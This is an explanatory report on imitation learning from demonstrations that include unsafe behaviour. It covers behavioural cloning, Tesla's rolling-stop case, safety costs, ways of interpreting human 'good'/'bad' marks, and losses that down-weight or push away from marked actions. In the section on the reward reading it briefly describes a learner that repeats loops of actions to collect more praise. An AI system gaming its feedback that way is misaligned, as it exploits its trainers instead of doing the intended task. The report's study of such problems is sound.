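# Imitation learning from demonstrations that contain unsafe behaviour, and how to use evaluative feedback on them

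## What is imitation learning, and why does it copy unsafe behaviour?

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of someone doing it. Engineers use it for self-driving cars, robot arms and one stage of training language models. It suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily score. Hardly any drivers, for example, could write a formula for how good each second of their driving was, so the recordings are used instead. This works well when the people in the recordings behaved well, but the machine also learns any unsafe shortcuts they took, and someone then has to go through the recordings and mark what it should not have learned.

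*A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) defines the basic vocabulary. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and sensor readings. An *action* is something the learner can do in that state. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). In this report, as in many papers, a *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and the actions someone took in them, without rewards. Gavenski and colleagues call that sequence a trajectory and use "demonstration" for a single state-action pair. They also prefer "teacher" to the more common "expert", because whoever supplies the recordings need not be an expert.

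### Behavioural cloning

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with the state as input and the recorded action as the right answer. Training looks for the policy with the lowest value of this loss, where N is the number of state-action pairs in the data:

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Each term is zero when the policy gives the recorded action probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. So training moves probability towards whatever the people in the recordings did, and the formula doesn't account for whether that was a good idea.

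Suppose a robot has to cross a room and reaches a state with a hazard straight ahead. The data hold 60 demonstrations that pass through this state. In 12 of them the robot goes safely round the hazard, in 45 it cuts through, and in 3 it turns back. The loss in this state is then

$$L = -\big(0.20\,\log \pi(\text{round}) + 0.75\,\log \pi(\text{through}) + 0.05\,\log \pi(\text{back})\big)$$

The three probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy can only raise one by lowering another. To find the best compromise, write p for the shares in the data and split the loss into two parts:

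$$L = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first part, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the policy. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy's probabilities match the shares in the data, so cloning gives going round a probability of 0.20, cutting through 0.75 and turning back 0.05.

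The loss at that point is 0.69, using natural logarithms. A careful policy that goes round the hazard nine times in ten, and splits the remaining tenth equally between the other two actions, has a loss of 2.42, so training that starts from this policy will move it towards the hazard.

A real network matches these shares only roughly, because it uses the same weights for every state, so what it learns in one state affects its output in similar ones. The robot's behaviour also depends on how it chooses an action from the three probabilities. If it samples according to them, it cuts through the hazard three times in four. If it always takes the most probable action, as many deployed systems do, it cuts through every time.

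Even a small share of unsafe demonstrations can make unsafe behaviour likely over a long task. If only 3 of the 60 demonstrations cut through, the cloned policy would cut through with probability 0.05. A robot that met 20 such hazards and chose independently at each would cut through at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### A car that rolled through a stop sign

A car seems to have copied human drivers' unsafe behaviour on a public road in 2023, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive using version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance software. Musk said that a neural network had replaced basically all of the more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ in version 11. At one intersection the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted stop marker without halting, according to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla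 CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*. Ashok Elluswamy, who directs AI at Tesla, said that only 0.5% of people in the company's data actually stop at stop signs. Musk added that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

If 0.5% is the share of approaches that end in a full stop, a policy cloned from the raw data would roll through 199 out of 200 stop signs. But Notebookcheck, which covered the same drive, reported it as the share of drivers who come to a complete halt at *all* stop signs, which is a milder finding. Tesla is not the only source of evidence for the habit. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles*, an on-road study in Los Angeles, found clear evidence of "California rolls" among many drivers. The habit is a safety problem as well as a legal one, since the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA,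 has said that failing to stop for a sign can increase the risk of a crash, as WHDH reported.

We can reasonably infer that the car learned its rolling stop from people, based on how Tesla trained it and what Elluswamy said about the data, but this inference comes from one drive. In an earlier and better-known case, Tesla recalled cars in 2022 for rolling through stop signs. Those cars were following a rule that engineers had "programmed", in the words of PBS, so imitation is not needed to explain their behaviour.

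In its *Article 39* submission, Tesla now tells European regulators that its network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". In the same document, Tesla asks for an exemption so that the car may exceed the detected speed limit when the surrounding traffic does. Tesla regards this as appropriate driving, but it would count as a violation under a speed-limit rule. Both judgements are about the same recorded behaviour, so we cannot tell from the recordings which one is right.

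### Safety costs and cost limits

Researchers write such a judgement down as a *safety cost*: a function c(s, a) that gives a number, zero or more, for taking action a in state s. Often it is 1 when the action breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. A *cost limit* b then says how much cost is tolerable. Together they turn an ordinary decision problem into a constrained one. In the form that Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, use, the task is to find the policy that solves

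$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b$$

Here r is the reward, a number for how well the task is going, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later steps count slightly less. The goal is to find the policy that does the task best among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit.

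If cutting through the hazard has a cost of 1, the cloned policy's expected cost for the single decision in the example is 0.75. A limit of 0.10 would let the robot cut through one time in ten, and a limit of 0 would forbid it. Because the constraint applies to the average cost, a policy can satisfy a limit above zero and still have some very bad runs.

An imitation learner is given only the demonstrations, not r or c, and writing the cost function by hand may be no easier than writing the reward. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) points out that what people want from safety is often nuanced and depends on context. According to Burnwal and colleagues, it is hard to specify a cost for every step when the concern is the toxicity of a chatbot's replies or the movements of a surgical robot.

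A simulator can easily compute the cost, so it can be used to grade a policy even when the learner has no access to it. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, grade their trained policies by the fraction of steps in an episode that incur a cost. A robot that spends 10 of its 200 steps inside a hazard has a *violation rate* of 0.05. (They call this quantity "misalignment".) In their simulated hopping, swimming and walking tasks, the cost also enters the training data. The safe demonstrations come from an agent trained with the cost taken into account, and Poole and Lee convert violations into "bad" marks, which they use in place of a human reviewer's.

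### Why safe demonstrations alone may teach too little

One remedy is to record only careful people. This removes the unsafe actions from the data, but it also removes many of the situations the learner will later encounter.

Supervised learning works when the inputs at test time look like the inputs in training. A policy violates this assumption because its own actions determine which states it sees next. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a car at a traffic light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly and the learner comes to rely on it. If the learner then brakes by mistake, its previous action becomes "brake", so it keeps braking in a situation that no human driver in the data was in.

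Such errors build up faster in longer tasks. Suppose a task has T steps, and in familiar states the learner errs with a small probability ε at each step. If it could recover at once, it would make about Tε mistakes. If instead its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it errs at every step after that, a mistake at the first step spoils T steps, one at the second spoils T − 1, and so on, so the expected total is roughly T²ε/2. With 100 steps and an error probability of one in a thousand, that is about 5 bad steps per run instead of 0.1. Spencer and colleagues restate a worst-case theorem that also gives a bound proportional to T², with the clone's total cost exceeding the expert's by at most T²ε.

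The self-driving company Waymo (2018) ran into this problem with a model trained only by imitation. The model drove smoothly and responded properly to stop signs and traffic lights in situations close to its training data. It behaved poorly when engineers disturbed the car's path or put it in near-collisions, and in one case it got stuck behind a parked vehicle. Training on a large dataset did not prevent these failures, because even that much data may never contain those exact situations.

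Careful demonstrators widen the gap in one respect, because someone who always keeps two metres away from a hazard never shows how to get out from its edge. More generally, Spencer and colleagues point out that if the demonstrator never visits a state, there may be no way to recover once an error leads the learner into it. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by letting the learner act and asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, which brings the error back down to order Tε. But a human must repeatedly supply the right action, which is often impractical for fast control tasks.

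The drift is not inevitable. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning did very well on several standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks are easy in that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data drives the error towards zero. In a setting of intermediate difficulty, where the demonstrations at least occasionally reach every state the learner will visit, the error grows only in proportion to T, with a constant that depends on how thin the coverage is.

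Copying unsafe actions is a separate failure from drifting off course. A clone that never drifts will still go through the hazard three times in four. More data of the same kind helps reduce drift, but it only makes the network reproduce the 0.75 in the example more exactly.

### A small expert set and a large imperfect set

Safe demonstrations are hard to collect and cover too few states on their own, so researchers often work with two collections. The *expert set* is small and contains only behaviour known to be safe. The *imperfect set* mixes safe and unsafe behaviour, but it is larger and covers many more states. In Poole and Lee's experiments, the imperfect set always has 50 demonstrations, while the expert set shrinks from 50 to 25 and then to 10. The 60 demonstrations in the example could combine an expert set of 10, which all go round the hazard, with an imperfect set of 50, of which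 2 go round, 45 cut through and 3 turn back.

How much the imperfect set helps depends on its *overlap*, which is how much of it resembles the safe behaviour in the expert set. When overlap is high, the imperfect set contains many safe stretches inside demonstrations that are bad as a whole. Poole and Lee built two navigation tasks with different overlap. In the first, the safe route runs diagonally through the middle of the map, where the imperfect demonstrations often go too. In the second, it follows the right and bottom edges, where those demonstrations rarely go.

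Other methods divide the data differently. Burnwal and colleagues instead use a small set of demonstrations known to be bad, such as recordings of drivers running red lights, alongside a large set of varying safety. Seo and colleagues doubt that one expert will often be both safe and good at the task, so they collect safe but perhaps slow demonstrations separately from fast but perhaps unsafe ones. They also use a larger unlabelled set for coverage.

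Cloning on the two sets pooled together treats every demonstration alike. DemoDICE and ReCOIL, the two methods that Poole and Lee take as their stronger starting points, try to do better by comparing whole patterns of behaviour. For a policy π, let d^π(s, a) be how often the robot ends up in state s taking action a when π is in control. DemoDICE, as *CEIL* (2023) gives its objective, looks for the policy that maximises

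$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{E}) \;-\; \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\beta})$$

where d^E is the pattern in the expert set, d^β is the pattern of the policy that produced the supplementary data, and α > 0 sets the balance. The first term pulls the robot towards expert behaviour, and the second keeps it within territory that the data cover. ReCOIL relaxes the matching, so that it can learn from data produced by any policy whatever.

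The appendix of *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) lists the three stages DemoDICE has in practice. First, a classifier learns to tell expert data from imperfect data, and its output serves as a makeshift reward. A second network then estimates long-run value from that reward. Finally, the policy trains by behavioural cloning that gives some recorded actions more weight than others.

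A drawback of the objective's second term is that it holds the policy close to the behaviour of whoever produced the supplementary data. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching (2023)* proposes a looser constraint for cases where those data are very poor. A more basic problem is that both methods judge an action by its resemblance to the expert set and receive no direct information about which actions are dangerous, so they can accept an unsafe shortcut that looks much like a safe path. Poole and Lee report that such methods often yield unsafe policies even when every expert demonstration is safe.

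### Evaluative feedback and three ways to use it

A person who watches the recordings can mark which behaviour was unsafe. *Evaluative feedback* is a judgement that an action or a stretch of behaviour was good or bad, without specifying what should have happened instead. Poole and Lee write it as a function h(s, a) that equals −1 for bad, +1 for good and 0 for no comment. In the example, a reviewer replays the demonstrations and presses a key whenever the robot enters the hazard, which labels the 45 unsafe passages −1.

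A *correction* contains more information than evaluative feedback because it specifies the better action, such as "go left here". DAgger collects corrections. They require a person who knows the right action and can express it in the robot's terms. Many people who can't steer a robot can still see that it has just done something dangerous.

A *reward*, like a mark of +1 or −1, is a number attached to an action, so the two are easy to confuse. But a learner adds up rewards over the whole future and seeks the largest total, so their sizes have to be meaningful when added together. A reviewer who presses "bad" twice for one robot run does not necessarily mean that it was twice as harmful as a run with one press, and what people do mean by such marks is a separate question.

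A *preference* is a judgement about which of two pieces of behaviour is better, and it doesn't show whether either is safe. If one run clips the corner of the hazard and another goes straight through the middle, a sensible person prefers the first, though both are unsafe. This is Poole and Lee's main objection to using preferences as a safety signal. The limitation lies in the comparison itself, because the person may know that both runs were bad but has no way to say so.

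There are three ways to train on the marks. The *direct route* uses them in the imitation loss to raise or lower the probability of the marked actions, without a reward model or comparisons. The *reward route* treats them as a reward or a cost, or learns one from them, and then optimises its long-run sum. The *preference route* takes pairs of segments (short runs of consecutive states and actions) from the demonstrations, uses the marks to decide which segment in each pair is better, and trains the policy on those decisions.

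## What does a person's "good" or "bad" tell the learner?

All three routes start from the same key presses, and each depends on an assumption about what they mean. Suppose a reviewer sees the robot turn back at the hazard and presses "good". She may think that turning back was the right move, or only that it was better than dashing through the middle as usual. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), interpreting such feedback correctly is one of the main challenges of learning from it, because the interpretation determines how the policy changes.

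### A reward, an advantage or a label

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) formally defines three ways to interpret a person's feedback. Here, f(s, a) is the number a person gives to action a in state s.

Under the *reward reading*, f(s, a) is the reward for that single step. The learner adds these rewards up, so marks on different steps can cancel out. If the robot cuts through the hazard for −1 and then gets two marks of +1 for a neat finish, its run totals +1 and scores higher than a safe run that the reviewer left unmarked. The learner can also repeat a loop of actions to collect more praise, a problem that Knox and Stone call "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that human trainers do not typically give one-step rewards.

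Under the *advantage reading*, the mark compares the action with what the learner would do on average:

$$f(s,a) = A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here Q is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in a given state and then follows its policy π, and V is the average of Q over actions drawn from π in that state.

Under the *label reading*, f(s, a) is 1 if the action is the one the trainer wants in that state and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on how the learner usually acts, and it doesn't measure how good or bad the action is.

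To see how far these can differ, suppose the robot's three actions at the hazard have long-run values of 10, 4 and 0, held fixed for simplicity. The cloned policy chooses them with probabilities 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75, so its average value is 2.2. The careful policy chooses them with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so its average is 9.2.

| Action | Long-run value | Advantage for the cloned policy | Advantage for the careful policy | Label |
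|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | 10 | +7.8 | +0.8 | 1 |
| Turn back | 4 | +1.8 | −5.2 | 0 |
| Cut through | 0 | −2.2 | −9.2 | 0 |

Turning back earns a "good" for the cloned policy and a "bad" for the careful one, because each is judged against its usual behaviour. A policy that *always* cuts through has an average of 0, so the advantage of cutting through is also 0. A reviewer who graded only against the robot's usual behaviour would therefore have no reason to press "bad" for a robot that drove through every hazard it met.

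The labels are also ambiguous. Shah and colleagues label an action by whether it matches the one intended action for that state, so turning back counts as wrong, but a reviewer who cares only about safety would probably accept it.

With perfect feedback, the choice of reading matters much less. Shah and colleagues prove that one algorithm, E-COACH, converges under all three readings, though possibly only to a local optimum. The main idea for labels is that a learner that always takes the intended action collects 1 at every step, which is the most any behaviour can collect. But the proofs require the learner to receive consistent feedback on every action while it is acting, so they don't cover a person who marks a few passages in a fixed set of recordings.

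### Feedback that changes with the learner

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue for the advantage reading, in which people judge an action against the behaviour they have come to expect, so the same action can earn praise early in training and criticism later. To test this, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing any green cells.

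The researchers first told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight through the green cells, alright dogs avoided them by a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path. The researchers had scripted every move. Each dog behaved as described for two episodes, then took the alright route in the third. Workers scored each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50.

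All workers saw the same first step in the third episode. Those who had been watching a bad dog rated the step 9.8 on average, while those who had been watching an alright dog rated it −18.3 and those who had been watching a good dog rated it −10.8. Only the bad-dog group differed significantly from the other two.

This is good evidence that a mark doesn't depend on the action alone, but it fits the advantage formula less well. When a dog always takes the alright route, the advantage of that route is zero, yet workers gave it the lowest average score. Perhaps they were impatient with a dog that wasn't improving. The alright route also never touched a green cell, so two of the three groups punished a safe step, presumably because it was slow. A learner that treated those scores as judgements about safety would learn to avoid a safe detour.

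MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, that puts the person's feedback straight into the policy update. With θ for the network's weights and α for the size of each update, it is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

A positive mark makes the action more probable and a negative mark makes it less probable. Many reinforcement-learning methods use the same update but need a second network to estimate the advantage, while COACH uses the person's feedback instead. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Treating feedback as advantage also lets the trainer gradually stop praising a good action without the robot unlearning it, because the action's advantage shrinks towards zero as the robot adopts it.

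### Marks on recordings, where nobody is learning

The robot in a recording does not improve as the reviewer watches, so she has no learner's policy to compare it with. She can still mark each run against a baseline, but that baseline will probably be the demonstrators' usual behaviour or the last few runs she saw. When 45 of the 50 imperfect demonstrations cut through the hazard, turning back may look good by comparison and get a +1. That +1 stays in the data while the learner improves, even though the advantage of turning back under a careful policy is −5.2. So if people's marks on recordings are advantages, they go out of date during training.

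The COACH update also requires that the actions come from the learner's own policy. If they come from a demonstrator instead, engineers can sometimes correct for the difference by reweighting the recorded actions, but this requires knowing the probability with which the demonstrator chose each one. Beck (2020) points out in *Human-Actor Human-Critic* that this probability is difficult to quantify for a human.

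Beck proposes having one person drive while a passenger uses a second steering wheel to show how far off each action is. Adding up the passenger's feedback would not work well, because recordings stop at arbitrary points and an action's total would depend on the recording's length. Beck therefore treats a small correction as a sign that the action has high long-run value, reasoning that the passenger has already taken the future into account. This interpretation suits recordings better than treating feedback as an advantage, because it doesn't depend on the learner's current policy. However, Beck's main experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show whether real passengers judge this way.

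Evidence on how much people's standards drift as they watch is weak. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants gave the first of two robots an average overall rating of 3.86 and the second 3.35, but individual ratings varied a lot. Poole and Lee's experiments can't settle the matter either, because marks computed from safety costs follow a fixed standard and a human evaluator marked only the navigation recordings, using a replay interface. Poole and Lee intend the human's marks as absolute answers to "is this behavior good or bad?", which would be more plausible if the evaluator followed a concrete rule, such as pressing "bad" whenever the robot touches the hazard.

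### Labels that are right with probability C

A label can be absolute and still be wrong. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, deal with this by assuming that each label is correct with probability C. Suppose a reviewer has marked an action "good" g times and "bad" b times. If the action is right, the probability of those marks is proportional to C^g(1 − C)^b, and if it is wrong, to (1 − C)^g C^b. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a result that depends only on the net count d = g − b:

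$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

If C = 0.8 and an action has two more bad marks than good ones (d = −2), the probability that the action is right is 0.8⁻² / (0.8⁻² + 0.2⁻²), or about 0.06. A single bad mark would leave it at 0.20. If the reviewer is right only 55% of the time (C = 0.55), two bad marks lower it only to 0.40, and at C = 0.5 the marks have no effect.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels in effect converts them to values, which Griffith and colleagues had said they avoided. The objection is fair about the arithmetic, but the count measures evidence. A second "bad" makes the learner surer that the action is wrong, but doesn't imply that the action is twice as harmful.

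The formula also treats every error as independent. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) notes that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. This matters a great deal when one reviewer marks many similar recordings. With C = 0.8, the formula takes 45 bad marks and gives a probability below one in 10²⁷ that cutting through is right. But if the reviewer has misunderstood where the hazard is, all 45 marks repeat the same mistake and provide little more evidence than one mark would.

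To choose actions, Cederborg and colleagues multiply the probability that each action is right by the probability the learner already gives it, then rescale the results to add up to 1. They apply this to a learner that also has a reward, but the arithmetic works for the clone too. If cutting through has a net count of −2 and the other two actions have no marks, the probability that each of those two is right stays at 0.5. The clone's probability of cutting through then falls from 0.75 to 0.26, while going round rises to 0.59 and turning back to 0.15. The marks only count against cutting through, so the preference for going round over turning back comes from the demonstrations. Griffith and colleagues assume that exactly one action is right in each state, so evidence against one action counts in favour of the others. Their version would lower the probability of cutting through to 0.16.

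Griffith and colleagues tested their method, Advise, on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. On their scale, 0 is the performance of a learner without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible reward. With correct labels on every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.54 and 0.11 for a method that turned labels into rewards. With C = 0.55, both methods gained much less, but Advise still scored higher, at 0.21 and 0.16 against 0.14 and 0.03. When the teacher commented half the time with C = 0.8, Advise scored slightly lower than the reward method in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17) but higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05). The teacher in every test was a program whose errors followed the formula's assumptions, which favours Advise.

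Someone also has to choose a value for C. When the true value was 0.8, setting C to 0.55 made the labels nearly useless, while setting it to 1.0 sped up learning in these games. But Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found that the consistency of feedback affected the final result much more than its frequency, and that extra advice from an inconsistent trainer slightly reduced the reward.

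### What people do with recordings, and what silence means

Cederborg and colleagues then tried the method with 26 people, who marked five-minute videos of Pac-Man games that the experimenters had played. This is close to marking demonstrations, since nothing was learning while they watched. A separate learner later practised the game using both the marks, with C set to 0.7, and the game's ordinary score.

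Over 1,000 practice games on one board, the learner averaged 426 points without marks, 444 with marks from a simulated teacher and 462 with marks from people. On another board it averaged 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, while people accepted several ways of winning. For safety, too, a reviewer who accepts every acceptable action is likely to be more useful than one who accepts only the best one.

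People said nothing about roughly 30% of the actions. Counting silence as "good" improved learning, even when the experimenters had told people that silence would mean "bad". Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may naturally treat silence as approval. They also suggest that the moves in the videos were better than random, so approving all of them would have helped anyway. That would not hold for a set of demonstrations in which most runs cut through a hazard, and counting silence as approval there would endorse every violation the reviewer missed. Poole and Lee give an unmarked step a 0, so the imitation loss acts on it as usual. This is safer, but the learner can still copy a missed violation.

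### A key press refers to something slightly earlier

A person's reaction typically comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, and a fast robot will have taken several more steps by then. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the paper that introduced a system called TAMER, share each press among the preceding steps. They choose a probability density ρ(x) for the delay x between an event and the press. A step that began t₂ seconds before the press and ended t₁ seconds before it then receives this much of the credit:

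$$c = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} \rho(x)\,dx$$

Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds. In one of their tasks, a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, and each step lasts about 150 milliseconds. They spread the credit from each button press evenly over the period from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds before it. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. In Tetris, the player makes less than one move per second, so people could give feedback on individual moves and Knox and Stone did not need to spread the credit.

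COACH uses a simpler correction for the delay in feedback to its wheeled robot, which makes a decision every 33 milliseconds. It matches each press to the robot's action six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds, and gives a decreasing share of the credit to the actions before that. Poole and Lee use a 600-millisecond window for their human marks, and several presses in quick succession add up to a stronger mark.

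A window can include steps that did not contribute to the unsafe behaviour. Suppose the robot takes 20 steps a second and the reviewer presses "bad" 0.3 seconds after it enters the hazard. A 600-millisecond window covers 12 steps, six of them from before the hazard. Marking those six as bad may be correct if the robot was already committed to going in. But they may be ordinary driving that also appears in the safe demonstrations, in which case the mark discourages something the robot needs to do.

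Sometimes people give feedback before an action instead of after it. Cederborg and colleagues describe earlier studies in which trainers used feedback to comment on what they expected the learner to do next, or just to encourage it. A backward-looking window assigns that feedback to the wrong actions. With recordings, at least, people don't have to judge at full speed. In Cederborg and colleagues' videos, Pac-Man stood still after each move to give people time to mark it.

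### Are people more reliable when they rate or when they compare?

There is evidence that people agree more when they compare two options than when they rate one at a time, although it comes from a task unrelated to safety. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) asked people to judge how human-like computer-generated gestures looked, either by rating single clips or by choosing between two. Reliability between raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for comparisons, a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.27). The two methods led to very similar conclusions about which system's gestures were better, but the rank correlation between their scores was only about 0.45, so a clip's rating was a rough guide to how it would do in comparisons.

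Ratings may be more reliable for whether a robot entered a marked hazard than for how human-like a gesture looks. Entering a hazard is closer to a matter of fact, while human-likeness is a matter of degree, and a rater has to invent a scale for it.

A study of robots moving among people suggests that reviewers' consistency also depends on the question they are asked. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people scored robot behaviour. Each scored 200 duplicates to measure self-consistency, and every pair of raters had at least 609 scenes in common. On one question, raters' agreement with their own earlier scores was "almost perfect" on a standard scale that allows for chance, and agreement between raters was mostly substantial. Consistency was generally lower on another question, where people could reasonably differ over how the robot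 should move to reach its goal efficiently. A reviewer who marks only safety violations may therefore be more consistent than one who marks good and bad driving in general.

Having two people label some of the same demonstrations can also give a rough estimate of C, based on how often they agree. If each is right with probability 0.8 and they err independently, they will give the same label 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The estimate will be too high if they share the same misunderstandings.

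### Learning from several kinds of feedback

Recent work combines ratings and comparisons with other kinds of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used ten simulated environments to train reward models on six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. No kind was best in every environment. Descriptions, which score a whole group of similar states and actions at once, generally did well, but demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, performance fell more for some kinds than for others.

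A program generated all of this feedback from the true reward. It rated segments by sorting their total rewards into ten bins, which assumes that ratings measure reward. It also left out comparisons between segments with nearly equal totals, which people would find hardest. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a human reviewer would do better with ratings or comparisons, and Metz and colleagues call for studies with people to find realistic error levels.

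In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a simulated robot learns a penalty for harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase. It chooses which kind of feedback to ask for by weighing what it would learn against the effort for the person. Breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild harm with a penalty of 5, and breaking one on a hard floor is a severe harm with a penalty of 10. If the person can only approve or disapprove, the robot treats every disapproved action as severe, but it can distinguish mild from severe harm when the person says how bad the action was.

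Ranking can blur the difference and, worse, mislabel unsafe actions. If both actions on offer are unsafe, the system selects one at random and records it as acceptable, even when the reviewer is perfectly accurate.

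## Can unsafe demonstrations be dropped, given less weight or pushed away from?

Suppose the reviewer's marks are correct, so each of the 45 passages through the hazard carries a −1. The simplest way to use the marks is to change how much each recorded action counts in the cloning loss. If step i has a weight wᵢ, the loss becomes

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

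Ordinary cloning gives every demonstrated action a weight of 1. A weight of 0 drops the action, a weight between 0 and 1 makes it count for less, and a negative weight trains the policy to make it less likely.

### Dropping and down-weighting

Dropping the marked actions leaves 15 passages, in which the robot goes round 12 times and turns back 3 times. The cloned policy therefore goes round with probability 0.80, cuts through with probability 0 and turns back with probability 0.20.

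With a positive weight w on the marked actions, the probability of cutting through is 45w / (45w + 15). A weight of 0.5 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.60, and a weight of 0.1 lowers it to 0.23. Lowering it to 0.05 requires a weight of about 0.018, which is nearly the same as dropping the marked actions. Intermediate weights make more sense when the marks are doubtful. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, an action marked as bad has a 0.20 probability of being acceptable, and an engineer might use that number as the weight. The robot would then still cut through 37.5% of the time, because so many of the demonstrated passages are unsafe.

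Engineers can drop either the marked steps or the whole demonstrations that contain them. Dropping whole demonstrations removes 45 of the 60 recordings, along with everything they show about the rest of the room. Dropping only the marked steps keeps that information, but it also keeps the earlier steps in which the robot lines up to drive through the hazard.

Dropping also gives the network no evidence that the action was bad. Driving straight ahead is correct in most of the room, so a network that has not learned to recognise the hazard may drive straight there too. Any unsafe passage the reviewer misses also stays in the data at full weight. If she marks only 40 of the 45 unsafe passages, 5 of the 20 passages left after dropping are unsafe, and the robot cuts through a quarter of the time.

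### Negative weights and the unlikelihood loss

A negative weight trains the network to avoid an action, but the loss then has no minimum. If each marked action has a weight of −1 and the other two actions keep their ratio of four to one, the loss is −3.3 when the probability of cutting through is 0.01, −6.8 when it is 0.0001 and −10.2 when it is one in a million. The reduction from 0.0001 to one in a million would barely change the robot's behaviour, yet it lowers the loss about as much as the reduction from 0.01 to 0.0001. Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, these pointless changes can make its behaviour worse elsewhere.

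Losses that push the policy away from unsafe actions can also disturb the choice between safe ones. A network usually computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. If gradient descent adjusts the three scores directly, the loss raises the score for going round faster than the score for turning back, so turning back becomes less and less probable even though nobody marked it as bad.

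One fix is to bound the penalty. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) do this by passing the log-probability of bad behaviour through a function with a finite range. They also prove that learning from bad demonstrations alone is not guaranteed to improve performance on the task, because every policy that avoids the bad behaviour then scores equally well, including one that makes a robot always turn back at the hazard.

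The *unlikelihood loss* has a floor built in. For each marked action, it is

$$-\log\big(1 - \pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

This loss is 1.39 when the action has probability 0.75, 0.05 when it has probability 0.05, and 0 when it has probability 0. Zero is its minimum, and its effect on the action's score shrinks as the action becomes rarer. If the reviewer catches all 45 unsafe passages, replacing their cloning terms with this loss gives the same probabilities as dropping the passages (0.80, 0 and 0.20). If she marks 40 and misses 5, the loss on the 40 partly counteracts the cloning of the 5, and the probability of cutting through is 5/60, or 0.08, compared with 0.25 when the 40 are dropped.

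Pushing away does more harm than dropping when marks land on the wrong step. Suppose that just before the hazard, the robot correctly drives straight in all 60 recordings, but the reviewer's late key presses mark that step as bad in 45 of them. Dropping the marked examples leaves 15, which all show the right action, so the clone still drives straight. With 15 unmarked examples and 45 marked ones, the unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of driving straight to 0.25. A weight of −1 would push it towards zero. The better approach therefore depends partly on whether the reviewer tends to miss violations or misplace marks.

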